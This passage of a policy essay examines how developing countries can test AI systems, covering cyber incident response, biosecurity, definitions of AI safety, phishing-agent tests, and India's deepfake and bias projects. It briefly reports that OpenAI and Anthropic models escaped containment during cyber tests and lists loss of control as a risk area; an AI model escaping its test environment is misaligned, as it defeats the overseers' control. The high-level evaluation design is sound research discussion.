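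A country without a testing institute can still be exposed to an AI test it had no part in. A company in Lagos could lose data because engineers in California misconfigured a network, and it might learn the cause months later, if the developer chose to disclose it. The government would then need someone the developer could call to find the affected systems. A national computer emergency team could do that job if its staff knew what to ask. The US institute has published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, which emergency teams elsewhere could adapt at little cost.

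The incidents also show the risk of having every country run dangerous cyber tests. OpenAI and Anthropic both failed to contain their own models, and a small institute with far less money and staff could do worse.

### Are developing countries more exposed?

Some people argue that poorer countries have more reason than Britain or the United States to worry about catastrophic risks. A country with weak disease surveillance may notice an outbreak weeks late, when it is much harder to contain. Attackers can keep exploiting weaknesses that other countries have already fixed if ministries are slow to install security updates. A government that imports its software has to wait for a foreign supplier to repair it. On this view, the same model is more dangerous in a poorer country. Orembo reasons similarly about credit scoring and welfare systems, so people who put present harms first cannot easily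 reject the argument in principle.

This argument considers how much damage an attack would do but not how likely one is, and an attack may be less likely in a country that few attackers care about. Ramakrishnan (2024), in *A Framework for Effective Risk Assessment of AI-Biotechnology Convergence*, a brief for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, examines the likelihood of biological attacks in India. In her view, the greatest threats there come from separatists and ethnic nationalists, who want broad support and would lose it by spreading a disease. Lone attackers would need costly equipment and long practice. She concludes that the AI of late 2024 was unlikely to bring about biological weapons, because it made information easier to find but did not make the laboratory work easier. The trial by Hong and colleagues is consistent with that judgement, at least for novices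 using the models of mid-2025.

Ramakrishnan still wants India to prepare. Indian policy discussions did not cover the misuse of AI for biological weapons, leaving a "policy vacuum". The country had biosafety rules but no full biosecurity framework. She proposes that India take part in exercises in which experts play the attacker, and that an Indian AI safety institute make biosecurity one of its themes. She also lists several dangers less dramatic than an engineered plague. Attackers might use AI to tamper with the refrigeration of stored samples or to find weak points in the food supply, and false information could disrupt the response to an ordinary epidemic.

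She also warns against hype, citing American officials who publicly insisted that biological weapons were cheap and easy to make. US intelligence later found that these claims had helped to interest al-Qaeda in such weapons. An institute that announces alarming results about pathogens could make the same mistake.

Segun and colleagues in Africa, and Chaudhuri and Shrivastava in India, also take catastrophic risks seriously. None of them has shown that their own country or region is more exposed than Britain, which would be hard to show in general. A ministry of health could check how many days it usually takes to confirm an outbreak, and a ministry of finance could check how long its servers go without updates. Those figures could make the argument much stronger or weaker for a particular country.

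### What a government could do with the results

A small country can do little about a dangerous foreign model except share its findings, so a critic could fairly conclude that the country would be paying for knowledge it cannot use.

For cyber risks this objection is mostly wrong, because potential victims can do much of the response themselves. After its April tests, Britain's AI Security Institute advised organisations to install security updates regularly, control who has access to their systems, configure them securely and keep full logs. A finance ministry can do all of that without Anthropic's involvement. The institute also tracks the pace of progress to help governments prepare, and works with bodies that advise businesses, such as the National Cyber Security Centre. A computer emergency response team in another country could use the published British results for the same purposes.

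Updates were good advice before Mythos existed, as the critic might reply, but the results bear on how fast a government has to move. A ministry might plan to replace its old servers over three years. If the length of attack tasks that models can handle doubled every 4.7 months, it would double seven or eight times in that time. The institute warns that its curve is not a forecast, but even half that pace would be a good reason to protect the payment system first.

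A government has fewer options for reducing biological risks. Ramakrishnan suggests that India require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences, which does not depend on any AI developer. Better disease surveillance would help against natural outbreaks as well as deliberate ones. Both measures would be worth considering even if AI models gave no help to people trying to make biological weapons, so test results would mainly affect how soon a government pays for them.

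Autonomy results are the hardest to use. An electricity company deciding whether to let an agent operate part of the grid would want to know how reliable the agent is. It would learn little from an estimate of between 11 and more than 270 hours, based on tasks that mostly involve software. It would learn more by trying the agent on a copy of its own system, which is a test of deployment risk.

A country can make all of these decisions without running the tests itself, but it needs a few people who can read other institutes' results and explain them to ministries. Whether it should also repeat the tests is a separate question. The more serious worry about relying on others is that they have their own interests. In his statement to the UK Parliament, Kyle promised to share British research with "our allies", which may not include everyone who needs it. The American institute's focus areas in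 March 2026 included shaping the international environment "to support the adoption of U.S. AI" (NIST, 2026). In the network, it aims to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

The conflict of interest is clearest with Chinese models. In 2026 the American institute assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Anyone can download these models for free and run them, which makes them attractive to governments with little money. An official in Jakarta who wants to know whether one of them is safe to use can read the American assessment, but it comes from an agency whose remit includes ensuring American dominance of international standards. Even if the assessment is accurate, she has good reason to want a second opinion. Her own institute could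 test the model without asking any company for access.

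## The case for one agenda that covers both

An institute in Jakarta that downloads a Chinese model to test its hacking skills could use the same copy to check the model's answers in Javanese. Different people usually do these two kinds of testing. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes a safety community that has emphasised technical guarantees and existential risk, and an ethics community that has put fairness, accountability and immediate social effects first. Some researchers think this division is a mistake and that governments should not copy it.

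### What should "AI safety" mean?

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing and deploying AI. On this broad definition, which they call the Safety Conception, work on bias, misinformation and privacy counts just as much as work on bioterrorism. They contrast it with the Catastrophic Conception, which limits the field entirely or mainly to catastrophes that future systems might cause. They think many researchers would accept the broad definition if asked but behave as if the narrow one were correct.

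Harding and Kirk-Giannini then ask which definition would be more useful. A good one should explain what unites the work that everyone already calls AI safety. Most of that work consists of experiments on existing models, and its methods for making models robust or interpreting how they work apply to many kinds of harm. A model can write both hate speech and bomb instructions because it learned from text containing them. A definition limited to catastrophes would hide what these harms have in common.

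A good definition should also help to reduce harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine one research community that ranks every project by how much harm it is likely to prevent, and another that considers only future catastrophes and so ranks other useful projects lower before assessing their merits. They expect the first to prevent more harm. They also worry that under the narrow definition companies could talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

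The result of this comparison is nearly true by definition, since a community that always picks the most useful projects will do better than one that rules some out. Real funders have to guess, and they may guess badly about rare disasters that have no victims yet. Reserving some money for catastrophes might then work better than making all projects compete. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes would keep its priority if it prevented more harm than the alternatives. They suspect it would not, but give no estimates.

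Other definitions divide the harms differently. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) limits safety to unintended harm. Biased lending and loss of control would then both count as safety problems, while voice-clone fraud and deliberate attacks using pathogens would not. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) compares such disagreements to those about justice, where people share a general concept but fill in the details differently.

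Harding and Kirk-Giannini write about a research field. They advise researchers on both kinds of harm to share conferences, funders to support both, and AI companies not to have separate ethics and safety teams. A government institute that followed the same reasoning would consult both kinds of expert when it set its priorities. To drop bias, it would have to argue that a bias test would prevent less harm than another test, or that another agency was already doing the work. Saying that bias is not a safety issue would not be enough.

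A research field has thousands of people who can cover many harms, while a small institute may have a dozen. Such an institute could accept the broad definition and still test for only one harm, as long as it had compared the alternatives. The definition also excludes some of the problems that worry Orembo. Harding and Kirk-Giannini place many questions of power, legitimacy and justice outside AI safety because these are not mainly about reducing harm. Whether a state may force citizens into a digital identity scheme would probably be one such question.

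### Two international documents

The International AI Safety Report seems a limited model for a combined agenda, although many countries contributed to it. The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had advice from a panel whose members came from more than 30 countries and international organisations, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. The first edition, in 2025, covered bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. The second dropped all four as subjects to concentrate on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The report explains that uncertainty is greatest there and that other bodies, such as the UN's scientific panel on AI, can examine the broader concerns.

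The narrower edition still covers several present harms. Its eight risk sections deal with criminal uses of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, jobs, and human autonomy. The section on criminal content cites a study in which listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80 per cent of the time, but reports that there is little systematic data on how often criminals use such tools. The section on manipulation is more cautious, citing a figure that AI produced only about 1 per cent of the content flagged as misleading on social media.

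In one of the report's forewords, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, writes that for India and the Global South, AI safety is "closely tied to inclusion, safety and institutional readiness". He asks for fair access to computing power and data, and praises tests of models and thresholds for dangerous capabilities. He does not mention bias, deepfakes or fraud, so the foreword is better evidence that India wants resources than that it wants the report to cover different harms.

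The Singapore Consensus is a list of research priorities rather than a review of evidence. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) drew it up after a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 participants from 13 countries. It groups the priorities into seven policy areas: cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, child safety and image-based abuse, mental health and consumer protection, AI agents in the economy, models anyone can download, and loss of control.

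| Harm | International AI Safety Report 2026 | Singapore Consensus 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | Covered under criminal content | Covered under child safety and image-based abuse |
| Fraud | Covered under criminal content | Mentioned in passing |
| Misinformation | Covered under manipulation | Mentioned in passing |
| Bias | Dropped as a subject after 2025 | No policy area |
| Biological weapons | Own section, with chemical weapons | Own area, with chemical weapons |
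| Cyberattacks | Own section | Own area |
| Loss of control | Own section | Own area |

Neither document separates present harms from catastrophic risks. Both include deepfakes, which already have many victims, but neither gives bias its own section. The Singapore Consensus calls for safety benchmarks in many languages, which would help with some of the failures that African researchers describe. But it excludes policy research and focuses on general-purpose systems, so a lender's own credit-scoring software would normally be outside its scope. A developing country that adopted either document as its testing programme could unintentionally leave out tests for bias.

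### Phishing, where one test can serve both

In phishing, an attacker sends a message that tricks someone into giving away a password or money. Suppose a Kenyan institute wants to know whether an AI agent can run a phishing campaign without human help. Its staff build a closed network of made-up people with social media profiles, inboxes and mobile money accounts, and instruct the agent to collect passwords and payment codes. The agent has to learn about each target, write a convincing message in Swahili or English, send it, and answer any replies. The staff record whether the agent refuses, how far it gets and what each attempt costs. Kenyan volunteers then rate how suspicious the messages look.

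*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) reports an experiment on part of this chain, in which language models wrote phishing emails based on the target's public social media posts. Participants, who did not know that the study was about AI-written phishing, rated these emails as less suspicious than real phishing emails. The result is worrying, although survey ratings do not show how many people would have clicked.

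A mobile money company could use the Kenyan results to decide which payments to delay. A ministry's security staff could use them to decide whether passwords alone are enough to protect official accounts. The test would also cover a step missing from the British simulation of an attack on a company network. That simulation starts with the attacker already inside, and phishing is one way to get in.

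The two users would interpret the same success rate differently. Suppose that one recipient in 100 falls for a message. A fraudster who writes to 100,000 households would have about 1,000 victims. An attacker who writes to 300 officials needs only one password, and if the officials respond independently, the chance that at least one reveals theirs is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. If a better model doubles the success rate to two in 100, the fraudster would have about 2,000 victims, but the attacker's chance would rise only to 99.8 per cent.

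More persuasive messages therefore matter a great deal to households but much less to a large ministry, which should assume that someone will be fooled anyway. The ministry needs to know what the agent could do with a stolen password, and the institute would have to run a separate cyber test to find out. The overlap covers only the first stage of the attack.

This overlap is easy to miss when experts divide up the subject. The International AI Safety Report excludes phishing from the scope of its cyber section and includes it in a table of threats only for comparison. In that table, the report judges AI "very likely" to have contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes, but calls its contribution to data and credential theft limited. An institute with separate fraud and cyber teams could give phishing to the fraud team and never tell the ministries what it had found.

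The international network has already brought the two subjects closer together. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint exercise in testing agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity. The members mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, a problem common to both parts.

### Farming advice and pathogens, which share little

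Gender bias in farming advice needs a very different test. Suppose an agriculture ministry offers farmers a chatbot. Testers could send it pairs of questions about the same failing maize crop, changing only whether the farmer is a man or a woman. Agronomists would compare the answers without knowing which was for the man and which for the woman. The testers would need speakers of the farmers' languages and would use the chatbot as farmers do. They should also interview women farmers, who might notice problems that the paired questions miss, such as advice that assumes the farmer owns her land.

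Testing whether a model gives help with pathogens requires virologists and secure storage for dangerous answers. The testers may also need a version of the model without safeguards, which only the developer can supply if the model is closed. The Boston trial with novices also required a stocked laboratory. The agriculture ministry could publish everything it learned, but the pathogen team might have to keep its most important results secret. A good result on one test would not help anyone predict the result of the other.

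Harding and Kirk-Giannini could fairly point out that both problems come partly from the model's training text. But that shared origin is less useful to a small institute than to a developer, because only the developer can change the text. The Singapore Consensus cites an experiment in which researchers removed material on biological hazards from a model's training data. The model then resisted attempts to teach it that material more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. Even if a developer took this precaution, the ministry would still have to check whether its chatbot served women worse than men.

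### Does a combined agenda hide the choice?

A director can include both tests in a programme at no cost, but when she has money for one more employee, she has to choose between an agronomist and a virologist. The main objection to a combined agenda is that it lets her avoid saying which she chose, or why. The Singapore Consensus has this weakness. Its contributors agreed on a long list of priorities but, according to its conclusion, did not all agree on how to rank them.

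If the programme doesn't rank the harms, whoever has the most money may do so. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) interviewed experts in AI safety and ethics. One said that at a conference that brings the two communities together, "the safety groups have money and presence". Another found attempts to bridge the two communities superficial. Two opinions don't establish a pattern, but an institute that depends on foreign grants and borrowed software could easily let better-funded groups set its priorities.

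The history of the International AI Safety Report also supports the objection. Its first edition was closer to a combined agenda, but the report dropped bias and other subjects when its scope narrowed.

Supporters of a combined agenda can reply that the two kinds of testing can share methods and staff, so doing one takes less away from the other. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) analysed 3,555 papers on AI safety and AI ethics, found several problems that both fields were working on, and recommends starting cooperation with those. One of the experts in *Studying People to Study AI* thought that the two communities' methods differ but that "the mental structure is the same". An engineer who can run an agent in a closed environment, keep good logs and check a judge model against human markers can use those skills to test for both fraud and cyberattacks.

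It is unclear how much money this would save, because a problem that appears in two sets of papers is not necessarily cheaper for one institute to study. The savings should be largest for running the model and for the technical side of scoring, and smaller for writing the tasks, finding expert markers and getting access to the system. Fraud and cyber tests on agents can share much of the expensive work, including the simulated network, so the second test should cost much less than the first. Tests on farming advice and tests on pathogens do not share their expensive parts.

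Relying on shared methods could also narrow the agenda. Automated tests are the easiest to share, and the expert who called the bridging superficial also said that the AI safety field does not yet accept human studies as a necessary part of evaluation. An institute that chose its tests mainly to make good use of its engineers would tend to neglect both interviews with women farmers and laboratory trials with novices, so both sides of the debate would lose something.

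The reply therefore works well for phishing and other tasks where agents deceive people or break into systems, and poorly for most kinds of bias and for biology. An institute could reasonably build a combined programme around the first group. For everything else, it should publish how many days its staff spend on each harm, including those that get none.

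## How developing countries test for deepfakes, bias and fraud

India's government has chosen 13 projects on safe AI since October 2024. Most build tools that detect or reduce harm, such as software that recognises cloned voices. Only five measure how AI systems behave. A ministry could therefore have a good deepfake detector without knowing whether its farming chatbot treats women worse than men.

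### India's thirteen projects

The projects belong to the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme. It chose eight in October 2024, as News On AIR's *IndiaAI Mission Selects Eight Responsible AI Projects* (2024) reported. It chose five more a year later from more than 400 proposals, according to *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025), a release from the government's Press Information Bureau.

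Three of those five build deepfake detectors. Saakshya, from the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs) in Jodhpur and Madras, uses several AI agents that look up reference material as they work. AI Vishleshak, from IIT Mandi and the forensic service of the state of Himachal Pradesh, covers faked video and audio as well as forged handwritten signatures. IIT Kharagpur is building a real-time detector for cloned voices, which might warn a victim during the call. The makers of these defences will have to test them, but those tests will measure how well the detectors work and reveal very little about the AI tools that produce the fakes.

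The fourth project tests models. Digital Futures Lab, a research group, and Karya, which pays people in India to produce data for AI, are to evaluate gender bias in language models used for agriculture and publish a benchmark for others to use. The fifth, Anvil, is a penetration testing tool from the company Globals ITES and IIIT Dharwad, a technical institute. Penetration testers deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. Anvil also counts here as model testing, though a bank could presumably use it on its own chatbot. It is the only one of the five that an institute could easily use to test for both present harms and serious cyber risks.

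The table below lists the first eight projects and their aims, which come from the Press Information Bureau table that accompanied the announcement. The classification in the last column is an interpretation of those aims.

| First-round project | Institutions | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Removing chosen material from open generative models ("machine unlearning") | IIT Jodhpur | Defence |
| Synthetic data and training methods that reduce bias | IIT Roorkee | Defence |
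| Less biased algorithms for medical images and diagnosis | NIT Raipur | Defence |
| Explainable, privacy-preserving AI that analyses people's activity in crowds | DIAT Pune, Mindgraph | Defence |
| Privacy-preserving training that withstands attacks | IIT Delhi, IIIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad, TEC | Defence |
| Tools for assessing the fairness of a model | IIIT Delhi, TEC | Model test |
| ParakhAI, a toolkit for auditing decision-making systems with citizens | Civic Data Labs | Deployed-system test |
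| Track-LLM, which addresses gaps in how testing frameworks cover the uses of language models | Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, TEC | Deployed-system test |

Across both rounds, eight projects build defences, three test models and two test deployed systems. The crowd project fits awkwardly in a safety programme because it builds a system for watching people. Someone worried about police cameras would probably prefer an independent audit of such a system to a more explainable version of it.

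The government's lists for the programme contain three projects on deepfakes and four on bias, if one counts the two that try to reduce bias in training data and medicine. Press coverage has made the programme look more focused on deepfakes than it is. ETV Bharat's *Govt Strengthens Rules To Curb AI Deepfakes* (2026) reported that a minister had told parliament in July about 13 approved projects "for deepfake detection", and Biometric Update's *India highlights deepfake detection projects as social media rules take effect* repeated the number.

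Fraud has no project of its own. The voice detector and the signature checker would catch some of it, but a scammer who used a chatbot to write convincing text messages would get past both. (Kenya has worked on fraud tasks in the international network's joint exercises.)

Few results have appeared. The fairness tool from the first round has a published paper and working software, but the five projects of October 2025 do not seem to have published any findings by early October 2026. They may have started late, since in March 2026 the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) still reported only eight projects under way and listed deepfake detection among the topics officials were evaluating.

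### What India has asked its institute to do

India planned its AI Safety Institute on a hub-and-spoke model, in which universities and companies would join and take on projects, according to IndiaAI's January 2025 announcement, *India Takes the Lead*. This way the government avoids hiring a large laboratory staff, but the country's testing consists of whatever these partners have proposed.

A committee that the electronics ministry formed in July 2025 described the institute's job in more detail in the *India AI Governance Guidelines*. It wanted the institute to:

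- test and evaluate AI systems for risk;
- draft standards, together with the metrics and test methods for applying them;
- promote tools for reducing bias, testing fairness and explaining decisions;
- train officials and advise ministries and companies;
- study the likely effects of AI on privacy, labour, competition and online safety;
- represent India in the international network of institutes.

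The institute would have no enforcement powers. If it found that a lender's software was biased, the Reserve Bank of India would have to decide what to do.

The committee did not tell the institute which harm to test for first. Its six categories of risk include bias, deepfakes, loss of control and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but biological weapons are not among its examples. It advised regulators to give priority to "real and present harm" or to threats to life, livelihood or well-being. An attack on a hospital's computers would qualify, because it threatens life. The action plan is more specific, and calls for tools for bias mitigation, privacy and deepfake detection in the short term. An Indian official who wanted to test frontier models for cyber risks could therefore cite the guidelines, but Anvil is the only relevant project on the list.

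In another part of the guidelines, the committee recommended that India govern the applications of AI and leave the underlying technology alone. This suggests that most tests should examine deployed systems, but only two of the 13 projects do.

The committee also proposed a national database of AI incidents, where companies, regulators and the public could report harms without the threat of penalties. The database could help the institute more than another detector would. For example, if reports showed that voice-clone scams were rare but loan apps caused thousands of complaints, the institute would have reason to change its programme. The database would still miss cases where people never learn that software rejected them.

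Shrivastava of the IndiaAI Mission said in October 2026 that the number of projects would grow once the government formally established the institute, Ayush reported.

### How to measure a deepfake detector

A detector gives each clip a score, perhaps from 0 for certainly real to 1 for certainly fake, and the operator chooses a threshold above which a clip counts as fake. Testers run the detector on clips whose origin they know and calculate the detection rate, which is the share of fakes it catches, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of real clips it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a high detection rate means little without the false-positive rate. Researchers often compare detectors by the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes a detector misses equals the share of real clips it wrongly flags.

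A detector's catch rate and false-alarm rate can both look good to a buyer even when most of its alarms are wrong. Suppose a platform checks 100,000 clips, of which 1 per cent are fake, with a detector that catches 95 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of real clips. It catches 950 of the 1,000 fakes but also flags 4,950 of the 99,000 real clips, so only about 16 per cent of its 5,900 alarms are right.

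The detector is working normally, but real clips outnumber fakes 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on real clips makes most of its alarms false. The seller could truthfully advertise 95 per cent accuracy, but a program that labelled every clip real would be 99 per cent accurate on the same material without detecting any fakes.

The result changes with the setting, as these invented cases show.

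| 100,000 clips | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% fake; catches 95%, wrongly flags 5% | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 50% fake; catches 95%, wrongly flags 5% | 47,500 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 1% fake; catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.5% | 950 | 495 | 66% |
| 1% fake; catches 80%, wrongly flags 15% | 800 | 14,850 | 5% |

A forensic laboratory, such as the one that works on AI Vishleshak, mostly receives clips that someone already suspects, so it may be close to the second row. A bank that screened every phone call for cloned voices would be close to the first row, or worse. Software that is useful to the laboratory could therefore be a nuisance to the bank. Blocking the payment after every alarm would annoy thousands of honest customers, but the bank could still use the software if an alarm led only to a simple check, such as calling the customer back on a known number.

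India has made this problem more pressing for social media companies. In February 2026, the government changed its IT rules to require platforms to label AI-generated material and check what users declare about their uploads, Biometric Update reported. A platform that relied on a detector for those checks would wrongly label many real videos as AI-generated. Some of them might show police violence or a politician taking a bribe, and the false label would benefit the police or politician shown.

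### Why detectors do worse on unfamiliar clips

The last row of the table shows what can happen when a detector is used on clips unlike those in its training data. A detector learns from real and fake examples, and it may pick up clues that have nothing to do with fakery. If most of the real voices were recorded in quiet studios, it can learn to treat background noise as a sign of a fake, and it would then label a real call from a farmer at a market as fake.

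Phone lines and messaging apps also make voice-clone detectors less reliable. A cloning program may leave faint traces at high frequencies, but these disappear when an ordinary phone line removes much of that range or an app compresses the clip. Compression also adds distortions that the detector may mistake for signs of a fake. New cloning programs leave different traces from old ones, so an unchanged detector can become less accurate over time.

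Voice-clone detectors can also fail on languages they weren't trained on. A detector trained only on English and Hindi hasn't learned the rhythm and sounds of Santali, a language of eastern India. It may flag real Santali speakers as fake too often or miss clones of their voices, and only testing can show which. Accents, age and switching between languages mid-sentence can cause the same errors.

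An average can easily hide this failure. If 90 per cent of the fakes in a test are in Hindi or English and the rest are in Santali, a detector that catches 95 per cent of the Hindi and English fakes but only 60 per cent of the Santali ones still has an overall detection rate of 91.5 per cent. Testers should therefore report results for each language separately and keep some languages, phones and cloning programs out of the training data, so that the test includes cases the detector hasn't seen. Sam Gregory's warning in Geneva that detection works least well for the people most at risk is a good reason to do both.

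The AI Vishleshak team evidently knows about the problem, since the project's full title includes "domain generalization" (working on material from unfamiliar sources) and robustness against people who try to fool the detector. It is unknown whether this detector or the other two achieve these goals. The minister's statement in July, as ETV Bharat reported it, described the detectors' aims but gave no error rates. A police force considering one should ask for the false-positive rate on phone recordings in its own state's languages.

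### How to audit a system for bias

India's bias audits predate its detectors. *Fairness Score and Process Standardization* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Agarwal, 2022) proposed that outside auditors follow a standard process and issue fairness certificates. One co-author worked at the Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), the government's telecom standards body, which later adopted a standard for assessing fairness.

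*Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard* (2025) describes the standard's three steps. Auditors begin with a questionnaire about the data, the model and the setting, and rate the risk of bias as high, medium or low. They then choose fairness metrics and set thresholds for them. Finally, they test whether outcomes differ between groups, such as men and women, by more than these thresholds.

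Whether a lender passes a bias test can depend on the metric. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for loans, and the lender approves 600 of the men and 450 of the women. Statistical parity difference compares the approval rates of all applicants, which gives a gap of 15 percentage points. Equal opportunity difference compares the approval rates of only those applicants who would have repaid. If the lender approves 560 of the 700 men who would have repaid (80 per cent) and 432 of the 600 women who would have (72 per cent), the gap is 8 points. With a threshold of 10 points, the lender fails on statistical parity difference but passes on equal opportunity difference.

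Neither metric is simply correct. The lender would say it should not have to approve people who will not repay. A women's organisation could answer that women repay less often because they earn less and own less land, so the second metric treats an old injustice as a neutral fact. Whoever chooses the metric and the threshold decides what the audit counts as bias, and a telecom standards body is an odd place to make that decision.

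The second metric is also hard to apply in practice, because a lender never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Auditors have to estimate this or look only at past borrowers, whom the lender had already selected. Testing for caste bias is even harder. If the lender doesn't record caste, auditors can only group applicants roughly, by surname.

Nishpaksh (Hindi for "impartial"), the fairness tool from India's first round, implements the TEC standard in software. Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal (2026) argue in *Nishpaksh* that widely used tools from IBM and Microsoft often fail to match local rules and national priorities. Their tool combines a risk survey, thresholds and metrics, and produces a report for certification. The government's AIKosh platform lists it for developers and auditors.

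The published test of Nishpaksh used COMPAS, a set of records about American criminal defendants. It found bias linked to particular attributes, which shows that the software works, but it did not measure bias in Indian lending or hiring. An audit of one Indian lender would be more informative but would need the lender's data. The tool handles only models that learn from labelled tables, according to IIIT Delhi, so it could examine a credit-scoring model but not a chatbot.

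Nishpaksh also combines several metrics into a single Fairness Score and a Bias Index. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) points out that open-source tools lack these. A single number is convenient for a purchasing officer, but the lender in the example could get a respectable average while failing the metric that women applicants care about. A certificate should therefore show the separate results as well.

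### Testing chatbots for bias

Chatbots don't approve or reject people, so auditors need another way to test them for bias. *BharatBBQ* (2025) adapts a set of short stories with questions to Indian conditions. An item of this type might read, "A maid and a bank manager were in the shop when a phone went missing. Who took it?" The right answer is that nobody can know, and a model that keeps choosing the maid is relying on a stereotype. A second version of the story says who took the phone, and testers check whether the model still answers wrongly when it was the bank manager.

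The benchmark covers 13 kinds of identity, including caste, religion and region, in eight languages, with more than 49,000 examples in each language. Five families of open models showed significantly more bias in Indian languages than in English, so it is risky to approve a chatbot for Assamese speakers based on an English test. Some of the difference might come from weaker understanding, because a model that misreads a sentence may fall back on stereotypes. If so, better language training might fix much of the problem, though the bias does the same harm whatever its cause.

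Methods designed for English can also fail outright in other languages. A common test swaps "he" and "she" in a sentence and checks whether the model's answer changes, but Bengali pronouns do not mark gender, so there is nothing to swap. *Cross-Lingual Probing and Community-Grounded Analysis of Gender Bias in Low-Resource Bengali* (2026) tried several approaches, including word lists, classifiers and translation comparisons, and found that English methods work poorly when applied directly to Bengali. The researchers also asked people in rural and low-income areas what bias looks like there, which is slow but necessary because a test is useless if it measures bias that no Bengali speaker would recognise.

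Unequal advice from a chatbot may matter more than stereotypes in a story it writes. *RupeeBias* (2026) tests economic guidance in four types of use, with 87 Indian demographic identifiers, in both English and Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English that many Indians write online. If two users with the same job and experience ask what salary to demand, and the chatbot suggests a smaller figure to the one who mentions a lower-caste background, the harm is easy to express in rupees. Even one question for each combination of use, identifier and language would require 696 prompts, which would be tedious to run by hand but easy to automate.

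The International Food Policy Research Institute's *How accurately do the large language models (LLMs) powering chatbots respond*, which was separate from the government's project, examined answers about women in Indian agriculture. Claude's answers encouraged women to learn their rights and open bank accounts, while GPT's stressed determination. The institute found this promising but thought the advice should reflect the obstacles women face in getting credit or land titles. Paired questions from men and women would not reveal this shortcoming, since both could get the same advice.

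In October 2026, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, said that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark", Ayush reported. That is too strong if bias counts as a safety issue, because researchers at IIT Madras have released IndiCASA, a dataset of Indian stereotypes, and a chatbot evaluation tool with more than 400 test cases, according to CeRAI's *Launches at the Conclave on AI Governance*. If Vatsa meant tests for dangerous capabilities, he may well be right. He also said that no models use independently developed Indian benchmarks. That is more worrying, because benchmarks don't protect anyone if developers ignore them.

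A newer platform, Voice of India, is aimed at buyers instead. A group at IIT Madras and the company Josh Talks launched it in August 2026. They plan to test models, then whole systems in real conditions, and then to audit them periodically after launch, according to Shinde's *AI4Bharat, Josh Talks launch Voice of India AI evaluation platform*. One of the first benchmarks is for banking. If the later stages happen, an independent platform will test deployed systems, which the government's guidelines seem to call for but its projects mostly leave out.

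### Kenya, Brazil and Southeast Asia

The best comparison with India's farming project is a Kenyan project, although the government did not run it. Researchers studied the questions farmers sent to iShamba, a digital advice service, over five and a half years from 2020 to 2025. They found that women took part less than men, and that the service had problems with language, very short questions and how it referred queries onward. *Mind the gap*, from CGIAR, an international network of agricultural research centres, describes how the team then refined and validated a model based on GPT-5 that takes account of gender, language and culture.

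This test of a deployed system found things that the Indian benchmark probably cannot. Questions put to a language model cannot reveal, for example, that women seldom use the service. But the Kenyan findings apply to one service, while the Indian benchmark could compare dozens of models. IFPRI's *Beyond the model* argues for evaluating farm-advice systems in the field because they have to work in local languages and in very different places. A government with little money could start as the Kenyan researchers did, with records that a service already has.

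Other governments have chosen rules or plans rather than tests. Brazil's Superior Electoral Court banned deepfakes from election campaigns in February 2024. Enforcing the ban requires a way to establish that a clip is fake, but the ban itself is not a testing programme. The leaders of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) agreed in October 2025 to set up a regional AI safety network, which Malaysia had promoted as that year's chair. The network will amount to a testing programme once its members have named a harm, written tasks for it and published results. The African safety institute that Segun and colleagues want is at an even earlier stage, because it has been proposed by researchers, not governments.

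| Place | What exists | Who leads it | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 13 projects, one with a published tool | National government | Mostly defences, some tests |
| Kenya | Audit and redesign of a farm-advice service | International researchers, with the service | Deployed-system test |
| Brazil | Ban on campaign deepfakes | Electoral court | Rule |
| ASEAN | Agreement to create a safety network | Regional body | Plan |

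The table is a reason to be cautious about claims that developing countries already run large testing programmes on present harms. Even in India, which has prioritised these harms in choosing projects, the published measurements come mostly from academic papers. The table is not a ranking, because a ban or a regional network may do more good than a weak test.

### Why local misinformation is the hardest to test

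Testers need something to check their results against. For deepfakes, they know which clips they made, for lending they have the approval records, and for fraud they can count the money lost. For misinformation, someone has to decide what is true, and the answer can change within days. A false rumour that a district's wells are contaminated can become true after a flood.

A misleading post may also use real content, such as an old video of a riot in one Indian state presented as last night's news from another. A deepfake detector would correctly classify the video as authentic, but the post could still start a fight. To catch the false claim, a tester has to recognise the place, the language on the shop signs and perhaps the weather. None of India's 13 projects appears to address this problem directly.

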